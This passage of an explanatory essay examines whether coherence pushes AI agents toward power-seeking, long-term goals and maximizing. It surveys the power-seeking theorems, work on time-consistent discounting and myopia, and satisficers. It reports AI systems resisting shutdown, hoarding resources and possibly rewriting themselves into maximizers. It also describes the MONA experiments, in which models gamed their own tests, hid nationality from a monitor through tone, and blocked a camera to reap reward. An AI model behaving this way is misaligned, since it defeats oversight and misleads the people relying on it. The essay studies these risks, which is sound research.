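In the state-based setting, Shah said he would first want to know why an AI would have preferences over world states. He thinks there may be good reasons, for example that people will want AI systems that pursue goals, or that training systems for particular tasks will produce a general kind of intelligence. But once we accept a reason like this, he says, we already expect goal-directed behaviour, so we don't need the coherence theorem to show that the AI cares about outcomes.

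Byrnes also expects powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future, and thinks they could have other preferences too. Two separate questions are whether those other preferences would last in a very capable system and how many utility functions over states would lead an agent to seek power.

Shah's answer seems right, but the theorem is still useful once we have such a justification. If we know that a delivery robot cares only about where a parcel ends up, and it takes the parcel to the right address from one depot, we can expect it to do the same from another depot if it can.

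## What share of coherent agents would seek power?

Shah's counterexamples show that a coherent agent need not gather resources or resist shutdown. Several researchers have tried to prove the weaker claim that most coherent agents would. In some environments, more than half of randomly chosen utility functions over world states favour keeping options open, but this majority can disappear if the functions are over histories instead.

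### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models Omohundro's claim that AI systems would acquire resources. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, so earlier events matter only through their effect on those states.

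Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning that it values all the region's states equally. Suppose also that it can collect resources there in a way that yields at least as much as it uses, as solar panels eventually generate the energy used to make them. If this takes nothing that its best plan needs elsewhere, then at least one of its best plans collects resources from the region. But another equally good plan might leave the region alone. To prove that every best plan takes resources from the region, Benson-Tilsen and Soares have to assume that the extra resources allow strictly higher utility elsewhere than the agent could get without them.

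For example, suppose an agent cares about a factory and can raise its value to 10 with the resources it already has, or to 13 with timber from a nearby forest. If the agent is indifferent to the forest, every best plan takes timber from it. This is still true if the difference between the forest's best and worst states is worth 2 to the agent, because taking the timber leaves it at least 1 ahead. If the difference is worth 5, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent might leave the forest alone.

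The greenhouse machine doesn't meet the assumption because it already has more fuel than it needs. The theorems apply to agents that could do better with more resources, and leave open how many agents are like that. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, described it as concerning strategies that tend to be useful for most possible ends, but the theorems don't measure the share of ends for which they are useful.

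Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and weights some regions more than others. If a region has no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns every bit in it, except perhaps one. If the region has some weight, the agent sets its bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. People living there would probably want some other pattern, which the agent wouldn't provide in either case.

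The philosopher David Thorstad objects that designers choose these weights. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that they would presumably give the region where people live a large weight, so that the agent would move resources into it. This would stop the agent from stripping the region, but the agent might still fill it with 1s. The designers would also have to make the agent value what the people there want.

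### Counting the rankings

To find out what share of agents would avoid shutdown, we need a way to count them. Suppose a robot can shut down or stay on, and if it stays on, it can go to the kitchen or the study. There are three possible outcomes, and the robot could rank them in six ways, ignoring ties:

| Ranking, best first | Best choice |
| --- | --- |
| off, kitchen, study | shut down |
| off, study, kitchen | shut down |
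| kitchen, off, study | stay on |
| kitchen, study, off | stay on |
| study, off, kitchen | stay on |
| study, kitchen, off | stay on |

If all six are equally likely, staying on is best two times in three. With nine rooms to choose from, staying on would be best nine times in ten. The robot stays on only to reach the room it likes best, so it doesn't have to value survival for its own sake.

We can get a similar result by swapping outcomes. If a ranking puts being off first, swapping being off with the kitchen gives a ranking that puts the kitchen first and so favours staying on. This pairs every ranking that favours shutting down with a different one that favours staying on. The rankings that put the study first also favour staying on, and they are left unpaired.

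Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned this into a general theory. Shah was one of the authors. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward at each step that depends on its current state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state s as roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions R it might have:

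POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onward. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't affect the reward for the state it's already in. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is off forever gets the same reward at every step. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the robot's power is 1/2. A robot that can stay in its room or move to another and stay there will choose the room with the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so this robot's power is 2/3.

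These figures depend on which rewards we expect. If we were certain that the robot got a reward only for being off, the off state would have the most power. To avoid relying on one set of expectations, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, or probability distribution over reward functions, and consider every version made by rearranging which states get which rewards. They say an inequality holds for "most" if, in every such family, at least as many versions satisfy it as satisfy its reverse.

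So "most" can mean as little as an even split. It also gives every version equal weight, though Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely to occur in practice. Their proofs rely on swaps like the one between off and the kitchen. If the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, every reward function that favours the smaller side has a partner that favours the larger.

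Turner and colleagues' main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize average reward over an endless future, so temporary rewards do not affect the average. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays in one "game over" state forever, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other lasting situations. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score. They caution that this result concerns where agents end up, and give an example in which seeking power on the way is a detour for most reward functions.

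The results also assume that the agent behaves optimally, which real systems rarely do in complicated environments. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the analysis to slightly suboptimal policies.

### What happens when agents care about histories

Now suppose the robot cares about its whole history instead of where it ends up. After deciding whether to shut down, it sends one more command to its wheels, left or right. If it's off, the command does nothing but is still part of the history. There are four possible histories: off then left, off then right, on then left, and on then right. A random strict ranking is equally likely to put any of them first, so shutting down is best half the time. Adding more commands doesn't change this, because each one doubles both the number of histories where the robot shuts down and the number where it stays on.

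In general, if the robot can choose among m outcomes after shutting down and n outcomes after staying on, staying on is best in this share of strict rankings:

n / (m + n)

With one outcome against two, the share is 2/3. With equal numbers, it's 1/2.

Alexander Turner, who led the work on power, himself writes that there is no instrumental convergence for utility functions over histories of actions and observations in general. If we know only that an agent is coherent about such histories, we can't predict what it will do.

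He also explains how the counts apply to coherent preferences. Each coherent preference ordering has a matching utility function, and relabelling the outcomes in one relabels them in the other. So the share that favours staying on is the same among the relabelled preference orderings as among the relabelled utility functions.

Coherence can therefore be evidence about behaviour. A robot that decided by tossing a coin would stay on half the time. If we learn that the robot has coherent preferences over being off, in the kitchen or in the study, but not how it ranks them, the probability that it stays on rises to two-thirds. If its preferences are over the four histories instead, the probability remains a half.

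An agent can seek outcomes without seeking power. A robot that most prefers being off, and gets around every obstacle to reach its own switch, is as outcome-seeking as one that heads for the kitchen. One reader thought these results could give a formal meaning to "goal-directed", as acting the way instrumental convergence predicts, but that definition would leave out the first robot. The share of state-based agents that seek power doesn't measure the share of all agents that care about states.

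Even for world states, the count depends on how we divide them up. Thorstad imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the only alternatives are the kitchen and the study, 80% of strict rankings put a Dreamland state first.

If we trust the count, we should expect most agents to enter Dreamland, and we'd have an easy way to make them harmless. We could object that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between different ways of counting sheep. That seems right, but it's a claim about what agents value, and the counting argument was supposed to work without such claims. The original two-thirds figure relies on a similar claim, that the robot is as likely to care about the difference between two rooms as about the difference between a room and being off.

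### More options and more power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. He distinguishes what would be useful to Sia from what it would be rational for her to pursue. A billion dollars might help Gallow get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he might fail. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the delivery.

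Gallow does find that Sia would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires or give her more choices later. But he finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He also uses "bias" in a weak sense. If Sia has ten options, she is biased toward any option she has more than a 10% chance of choosing, even if she probably won't choose it.

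In the example with two rooms, survival and having more choices go together. Suppose instead that the robot will be locked in the kitchen if it stays on. There are now only two outcomes, and each is best half the time. Having more choices can also have drawbacks, since deciding takes longer and others may resent an agent with more options than they have. Thorstad adds, drawing on Gallow, that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

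In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks there is still some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He assumes that agents maximize expected utility, though he's sceptical of the argument that the risk of sure losses will make them do so. He measures an agent's power by the lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about. He then considers an agent whose utility function is drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no utility function and makes complete indifference almost impossible.

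How likely this agent is to choose the more powerful of two positions depends on what "more powerful" means:

| What the stronger position offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
| --- | --- |
| Every lottery in the weaker position, and others | More likely than the weaker position |
| Room to improve on every lottery in the weaker position, whatever the agent wants | Probability 1 |
| Every lottery in the weaker position after relabelling the outcomes, and others | At least as likely as the weaker position, but sometimes no more likely |

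Every such agent could prefer a stronger position. Suppose, for example, that an agent values three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. In the weaker position, each outcome has a probability of 1/3, so the agent's expected utility is 0.5. In the stronger position, the agent can shift 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Shifting them from the worst to the best raises its expected utility to 0.6. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes would gain from being able to do this. This one would even accept up to a 1/6 chance of the worst outcome for a 5/6 chance of the stronger position, since 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5.

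Relabelling gives a weaker result, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. Call the outcomes an apple, a banana and a cherry. One position gives a 1/2 chance of the apple, 1/3 of the banana and 1/6 of the cherry. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries:

- 1/3 apple, 1/2 banana, 1/6 cherry
- 1/6 apple, 2/3 banana, 1/6 cherry

An agent is no more likely to choose the position with two lotteries than the position with one. An agent that prefers apples to bananas will take the single lottery, an agent that prefers bananas will take the other position, and the two preferences are equally likely. The position with two lotteries still seems more powerful, because swapping the apple and the banana turns the single lottery into one of them.

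Gallow warns that we could make power useful by definition, for example as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up. He says free birthday candles are useful in that sense too. Tarsney accepts that some of his proofs are elementary, but points out that they also show when agents would take risks to gain power. The proofs also support some claims about survival. If doing nothing while alive leads to the same results as being destroyed, an agent that survives can bring about everything it could have brought about if destroyed, and usually more.

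Real choices usually open some options and close others, so neither position offers every option the other does. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that works for random agents can rank every pair of positions, so in many cases we can't predict what an agent will do without knowing its goals. He thinks prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent with complete control could bring about anything it could from any other position. But as Gallow's milk example shows, we'd still need to know what the agent would lose by trying.

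### Trained goals aren't random

An agent with a fixed goal has no reason to care what agents with relabelled goals would do, so a claim about "most" goals can only describe our uncertainty about which goal an AI will have. Thorstad argues that we should consider the AI's designers when we judge which goals are likely. He imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Helping comes first in only a quarter of the possible rankings, but we don't conclude that a reasonably moral person will probably do one of the other three.

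Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but argue that it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. In a later paper that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that changing the rewards used in training would change the goals an advanced system learns, and that most reward settings would produce systems that tend to seek power. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond what they have proved.

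He also distinguishes seeking some power from seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. He hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the law. A system could have similar limits. Designers might, for instance, have it multiply the utility of each act by the probability that people would judge the act not to be catastrophic. An act worth 100 with a 10% chance of passing would then score 10, less than the 47.5 for an act worth 50 with a 95% chance. This would help only if designers could get the system to adopt that rule and estimate the probabilities honestly. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether unwanted tendencies will be hard to remove from AI systems.

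Gallow likewise thinks it's reasonable to expect that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire, though he sets the point aside for the sake of argument. Such training could make power-seeking rarer or more common than we would expect from the counts. If people train the robot to shut down when asked, and it comes to want that, it will shut down even though two-thirds of random rankings favour staying on. But if they train a system to maximise a business's profit over several years, and it comes to want that, it will usually do better by staying on and having more money to invest.

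## Does consistency over time require long-term goals?

The danger from an outcome-seeking system depends partly on its horizon, meaning how far into the future its preferences extend. Coherence doesn't require a long horizon. An agent that keeps abandoning its plans wastes effort, but an agent can carry out every plan it makes without having any preferences about what happens next week.

An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it earlier judged best, unless it learns something new. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked when this happens. He imagined a person who decides how to spread a fixed stock of goods over the coming years and can reconsider at any time. Strotz found that the person will usually depart from the plan even if everything turns out as expected.

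This happens because the weight someone gives to a future pleasure can depend on its date or on how far away it is. Strotz's example is drinking champagne on 26 September. If the day matters to him because it's his birthday, it matters as much in June as in August. If it matters less in June only because it is far away, it can matter more as the day approaches, and he may then want to spend more on it than he planned.

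### Consistent at any discount rate

Agents that discount delayed rewards usually do so exponentially, multiplying the value of a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can have 100 at step 10 or 110 at step 11. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so the agent's choice always depends on whether 110γ is greater than 100. With γ = 0.95, 110γ is 104.5, so the agent prefers the later reward at both step 0 and step 10. With γ = 0.9, 110γ is 99, so the agent prefers the earlier reward at both steps, and is just as consistent despite being less patient.

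The same is true of an agent with γ = 0, which cares only about the present step. It is indifferent between the two rewards until step 10, and then it takes the reward of 100. It never goes against an earlier preference, because it never had a preference about the future.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures how far ahead a discounting agent effectively looks as the number of steps it takes to accumulate half of the total discount weight. This is about 14 steps for a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and about 69 for γ = 0.99. He points out that for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. So a consistent agent can perform badly at a task because it is short-sighted, and making it more consistent won't help.

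Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out which ways of weighting the future are consistent. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k such that:

d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for every t from k onward

The agent can start with almost any list of weights for future dates, as long as it later keeps the same proportions between them. The equation fails for the agent with γ = 0, but only because that agent goes from being indifferent to having a preference, without ever reversing one.

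Many horizons fit this condition. An agent that gives equal weight to every step until step 100, and none afterwards, has a horizon that shrinks as step 100 approaches. Hutter describes an agent that gives step k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). At step 10, half of the remaining weight falls within the next 10 steps, and at step 1,000, half falls within the next 1,000. This agent's horizon grows as it ages, but it never goes back on a plan.

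### Preferences that reverse

Strotz showed that if an agent's weights depend only on distance, exponential discounting is the only kind that guarantees consistency. Economists often describe people with a different formula, hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. One version gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5t). The same choice then looks different from different steps:

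| Viewed from | 100 at step 10 is worth | 110 at step 11 is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 0 | 100/6 ≈ 16.7 | 110/6.5 ≈ 16.9 |
| Step 2 | 100/5 = 20 | 110/5.5 = 20 |
| Step 10 | 100 | 110/1.5 ≈ 73.3 |

Lattimore and Hutter note that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Similarly, the agent at first plans to wait for the 110, is indifferent at step 2, and prefers the 100 from then on.

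A trader could exploit this reversal. Suppose the agent holds a claim to the 100. At step 0 it will pay a small fee to exchange that claim for the 110. At step 10 it will pay as much as 26 to change back, so it ends up with its original claim after paying two fees. An agent that foresaw the second exchange would refuse the first. This puts some pressure on the agent to change, but it isn't obvious that the change would give it longer-term goals.

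### Three ways to be short-sighted

People use the word "myopic" for several kinds of agent, which differ in whether they are consistent. Suppose it is Monday:

| Agent | Cares on Monday about | Cares on Tuesday about | Consistent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present-only | Monday | Tuesday | Yes |
| Fixed end date | Monday to Wednesday | Tuesday and Wednesday | Yes |
| Moving window | Monday to Wednesday | Tuesday to Thursday | No |

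Suppose each agent can choose a reward of 1 on Wednesday or a reward of 5 on Thursday, and can change its mind until Wednesday. The present-only agent has no preference until Wednesday, when it takes the 1. The agent with a fixed end date wants the 1 throughout, because it gives Thursday no weight. On Monday, the agent with a moving window also wants the 1, because Thursday lies outside its window. On Tuesday, its window includes Thursday, so it switches to the 5.

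In an extreme case, a moving window can lead an agent to never collect any reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. It can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. At step 1 the agent decides to wait for 2/3, and at step 2 it decides to wait for 3/4. It gets nothing because it always plans to collect at the next step.

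Programs that play games such as chess often use a moving window, searching a fixed number of moves ahead at each turn. Lattimore and Hutter say serious inconsistency seems rare in practice, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way. The pressure to replace a moving window may therefore be weak in many environments.

### The repair today's self would want

Strotz describes two ways to deal with inconsistency. One is precommitment, in which people restrict their own later choices, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz chose to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the money. The other is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow. (The resolute chooser would instead keep to the original plan without any such device.)

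Suppose the agent with a moving window could rewrite its own preferences on Monday. If it does nothing, its Tuesday self will choose the 5 on Thursday, which has no value to the Monday self. The Monday self would therefore give up almost 1 to make sure its Tuesday self takes the 1 on Wednesday. The simplest way is to make the Tuesday self stop caring about anything after Wednesday. That would turn the moving window into a fixed end date, and the Tuesday self's horizon would be two days instead of three. The Monday self has no reason to lengthen the Tuesday self's horizon, because a longer horizon would help only on days the Monday self doesn't yet care about.

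An agent can also fix the problem without changing its preferences. If the agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example knows that its later selves will have their own windows, it can treat them as other players in a game. In one stable arrangement, the agent collects the reward at any even-numbered step. It waits at step 1 and collects 2/3 at step 2, because it expects to get nothing at step 3 if it waits again. It no longer loses everything, though it still looks only two steps ahead.

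Hyperbolic discounting is a harder case for the view that repairs don't lengthen horizons. Suppose the agent with weights of 1/(1 + 0.5t) makes its successors keep the weights it has at step 0. This raises the value its step-10 self places on a reward ten steps away from 17% to 55% of an immediate one, since the original weights for steps 10 and 20 are 1/6 and 1/11. Becoming consistent does make the later agent more far-sighted. But the agent already cared about step 20 at step 0, and the change only stops later selves from neglecting it. An agent with no concern for distant steps wouldn't acquire any this way.

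Developers have a practical reason to make agents consistent over time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) presents a way to train reinforcement learning agents with discount functions other than the exponential one. Its time-consistent version reached high returns faster than an earlier inconsistent method. The method allows many different discount functions, so developers still choose how much the future matters to the agent.

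### Do short-sighted agents stay short-sighted?

An agent that cares only about the present has no reason to give its successor a longer horizon or to prevent it from having one. It would accept a small immediate reward in exchange for letting someone make it care about the next century. So an agent that is consistent and short-sighted today won't necessarily stay short-sighted. Its horizon may depend on outside influences, especially the process that trains it.

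In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski tried to describe systems that pursue a result through some of their effects and ignore others. For example, a program that predicts traffic could become more accurate by fitting its forecasts to the traffic, or by publishing forecasts that come true because they change where people drive. Many training methods treat each example as independent of the program's earlier outputs, so they reward it only for fitting its forecasts to the traffic.

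Demski called his own picture of this "directionality". He linked it to what the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger called "myopia", in which a system ignores later effects. In the comments on the post, Hubinger connected the subject to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. An AI that gave no weight to anything after training would have no reason to behave well during training in order to gain trust for later. Demski came to think that his different notions weren't equivalent and that myopia might be the weaker condition.

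It is unclear whether training would keep a system like this. Another commenter thought training might first produce a deceptively aligned system, which behaves as its developers want while pursuing a goal of its own. This was a conjecture, but experiments have shown that training meant to be myopic can produce behaviour whose benefits come later.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game that an agent plays against its own past self. At each step it can cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it did at the step before:

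| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. An agent that maximizes only immediate reward should therefore always defect, even though cooperating would earn it more in the long run. When Krueger and colleagues trained agents with an ordinary learning method and γ = 0, the agents almost always learned to defect.

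Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%. Many of the learners then cooperated, especially in large populations. Each learner still adjusted to immediate rewards, but those that had cooperated earlier tended to score better and so to be copied. They call the benefit of cooperating a hidden incentive because it was already there, but the ordinary method didn't respond to it.

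Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate, sometimes had the same effect as population-based training. In three of the five runs shown, the agent went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time, even with γ = 0. An agent that has been cooperating mostly gets the 0 for cooperating twice in a row, while one that has been defecting mostly gets the −1/2 for defecting twice. The agent can therefore credit its current action with a benefit that came from its previous one.

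Moving the learners between copies of the game, so that one learner's cooperation benefited another, reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The same remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further.

These results are good evidence that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but weaker evidence about an agent's goals. In the runs with population-based training, an agent's whole policy in the game was a single number, its probability of defecting. Such an agent can't represent a later reward, let alone find another way to get it if cooperation stops working. Selection over a longer period gave it a habit that leads to higher reward later, but that habit alone isn't outcome-seeking.

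Competition between agents could also favour long horizons. Suppose two trading programs each start with $100 and earn 10% a year. After 20 years, a program that pays out its profit every year still has $100, while one that reinvests it has about $673. If control over the market depends on wealth, far-sighted programs will come to dominate it.

This argument seems sound where gains accumulate and nobody intervenes. But the pressure it describes is separate from coherence pressure, because a program that pays out its gains may be perfectly consistent and still lose to one that reinvests them. The most successful time horizon also depends on the competition. If investors shut down any program that misses a payment this quarter, a program that waits 20 years for its return won't survive. A program could also reinvest because its owner told it to, without caring about the owner's future wealth.

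### Getting foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to get the benefits of foresight while training systems short-sightedly. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and Shah was the senior author. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards at later steps strengthen the earlier actions that led to them. In MONA, each action is strengthened only by its own immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

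reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system scores well with a strategy its designers wouldn't want. A system trained this way has no incentive to set up a trick now that earns reward at a later step. It can still learn to do things with long-term benefits, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings:

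- Writing code. A language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very easy tests, so its programs scored well and did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its programs did better on the separate tests.
- Judging loans. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer. A monitor penalized any mention of it, but ordinary training led the model to signal it through tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, and the model did about as well as it could without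 that information.
- Moving blocks. An agent in a simple grid earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. Agents that optimized over enough steps learned to block the camera with one block and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

In each setting both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far back each method applied them to earlier steps. But the settings were simple. The two with language models had only two steps, and in the coding task the experimenters told the model it was a bad programmer to leave it room to improve.

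The source of the approval also matters. In another version of the loan task, the experimenters calculated approval by letting an unchanging copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The trained model again learned to signal nationality. The approval now contained information about actual outcomes, which restored the incentive to influence them.

Farquhar and colleagues also considered a moving window, in which the agent optimizes over the next few steps instead of only one. In the block task, a longer window tended to improve performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera. They warn that the effects are hard to predict, because rewards beyond the current window influence the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards inside it. The agent with the three-day window had the same difficulty on Monday, since its plans depended on what it would prefer on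 Tuesday.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. It may also rule out excellent strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance, like the AlphaGo move that expert Go players first thought was a mistake. Developers who compete on performance might therefore be reluctant to use it. Farquhar and colleagues thought the risks from early 2025 systems were still limited, so they didn't recommend MONA for them. MONA removes one incentive from training, but they add that a model could still pursue a long-term plan for some other reason.

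### Long tasks and distant concerns

The length of the tasks an AI can complete is different from how far ahead it cares, though people may use "horizon" for both. A stonemason can spend his whole career on a cathedral that takes a century to build, following someone else's drawings and caring only about his wages. Someone can also care deeply about the year 3000 but be unable to complete even a short project.

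An AI could be like the stonemason. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained to predict one token at a time can still write coherent paragraphs. Similarly, a system trained with MONA might complete a project lasting months because an overseer approved of each step, even though the earlier steps were never reinforced by rewards from the end of the project. Completing the project would show that the system could keep track of a long plan, but not that it wanted the result.

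The two kinds of horizon may still occur together in practice. Developers often train systems on long tasks by rewarding the final result, and ordinary reinforcement learning then strengthens the early actions that helped produce it. A system trained this way has an incentive to care about what happens up to the end of the task, but its goals may or may not extend further. To judge how far ahead it cares, it helps to know which rewards shaped its actions as well as how long a task it can finish.

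## Does coherence turn satisficers and agents with bounded utility into maximizers?

A machine that wants only ten paperclips seems less worrying than one that always wants more, and several researchers have hoped to build AI systems that stop at "good enough". Coherence rules out one common way of building them, but it doesn't require an agent to want more than it already does; an agent with a ceiling on its utility is already coherent. The greater problem is that an agent with modest goals may still take extreme measures to make sure it achieves them, or build something that does.

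### Three kinds of "good enough"

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for the way people choose when they lack the time or information to find the best option. Someone selling a house can't wait to see every possible offer, so they settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Designers of AI systems like this rule because they hope it will keep a powerful system from doing anything drastic.

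When chance comes into it, "good enough" can mean several things. Suppose an AI makes paperclips, each clip is worth one unit of utility, and nine clips are enough. The designers could give it:

- An expected-utility threshold. The AI accepts any option that yields at least nine clips on average.
- An outcome threshold. Nine or more clips count as success and anything less as failure, and the AI picks the option with the best chance of success.
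- A utility ceiling. Each clip up to the ninth adds to the score and later ones add nothing, and the AI picks the option with the highest average score.

These rules disagree about simple choices:

| Option | Average number of clips | Chance of at least nine | Average score with a ceiling of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine for certain | 9 | 100% | 9 |
| Eight for certain | 8 | 0% | 8 |
| 50% chance of 20, otherwise none | 10 | 50% | 4.5 |

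With the expected-utility threshold, the AI accepts the gamble and rejects the eight clips. With the outcome threshold, it also prefers the gamble to the eight clips, but it prefers a guaranteed nine clips to either. With the ceiling, it prefers the eight clips to the gamble.

A satisficer with an expected-utility threshold and an AI with bounded utility can choose very differently. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's short post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) started much of this debate. One of its readers imagined a 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips. That gamble yields ten paperclips on average, so it passes the satisficer's threshold, although the AI would almost certainly end up with nothing. An AI with bounded utility would much rather have nine paperclips for certain.

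### What coherence rules out

The expected-utility threshold violates independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change how the agent ranks them. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the agent can choose between a lottery worth 20 and one worth 10. Both are acceptable, so it ranks them equally. If each is mixed evenly with an outcome worth 0, the mixtures are worth 10 and 5. Only the first is acceptable, so the agent now ranks it above the second.

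The agent's preference can also disappear when both options are mixed with a third. It prefers a lottery worth 10 to one worth 8, because only the first is acceptable. Mixing each lottery evenly with something worth 20 raises their values to 15 and 14. Both are now acceptable, so the agent no longer minds which it gets.

A trader can sometimes profit from this. Suppose one ticket pays 21 if a coin lands tails, another pays 11 if it lands tails, and neither pays anything on heads. Before the toss, the agent holds the 11 ticket, which is worth 5.5, and pays 0.1 to exchange it for the 21 ticket, which is worth 10.5. The coin lands tails, and the trader offers to swap the tickets back for another 0.1. The agent may agree, since it would finish with 11 − 0.2 = 10.8, which is still enough, but it would have paid a total of 0.2 to end up with the ticket it began with.

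But the agent may also refuse, since 20.9 is enough too. A designer could make this pump fail by adding a rule that the agent keeps what it has whenever that is acceptable. Even without the rule, once the coin has landed the trader can take only the surplus above 10, which the agent doesn't care about. So the threshold leaves the agent open to exploitation, but the agent has little reason to prevent it.

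Suppose the agent decides to become coherent anyway. It has at least two ways to do so:

- It could maximize its original utility. It would then prefer 20 to 10, and prefer the mixture worth 10 to the mixture worth 5.
- It could maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome. If the original choice was between 20 for certain and 10 for certain, both have a 100% chance of being acceptable. After the even mix with 0, both have a 50% chance. The agent would be indifferent each time.

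A ceiling of 10 would also work, since the sure outcomes would both score 10 and the mixtures would both score 5. Only the agent that maximizes its original utility always wants more, and the axioms don't favour it over the others. The agent's past behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. It used to accept risky gambles with a high enough average, as a maximizer of the original utility would, but it was also content with 10. If Grace is right that agents resemble their former selves after such reforms, an agent that was content with enough might well stay that way.

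### Would a satisficer rewrite itself?

Armstrong argued that satisficers would become maximizers for a different reason. His example is an agent with an expected-utility threshold of nine paperclips, which is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. He compares how much utility U we should expect if a maximizer is in charge with how much we should expect if a satisficer is:

E[U, with a maximizer] ≥ E[U, with a satisficer]

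This holds because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong sets aside cases in which other agents punish maximizers.) A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its threshold could instead turn itself into a maximizer and leave the plan to its new self. If the system can already improve itself, this may be easier. Armstrong concludes that unless we can program very good rules against becoming a maximizer, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

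The inequality shows that the satisficer would permit rewriting itself, which is weaker than wanting to. If keeping its present design is worth 9.5 paperclips and rewriting itself is worth 12, both options meet a threshold of nine. The agent might choose whichever is easier, but only if it prefers easy options, and having a threshold doesn't give it that preference. Such a preference could also lead it to leave its code alone, since buying a box of ten paperclips, if it can, is surely easier than redesigning itself.

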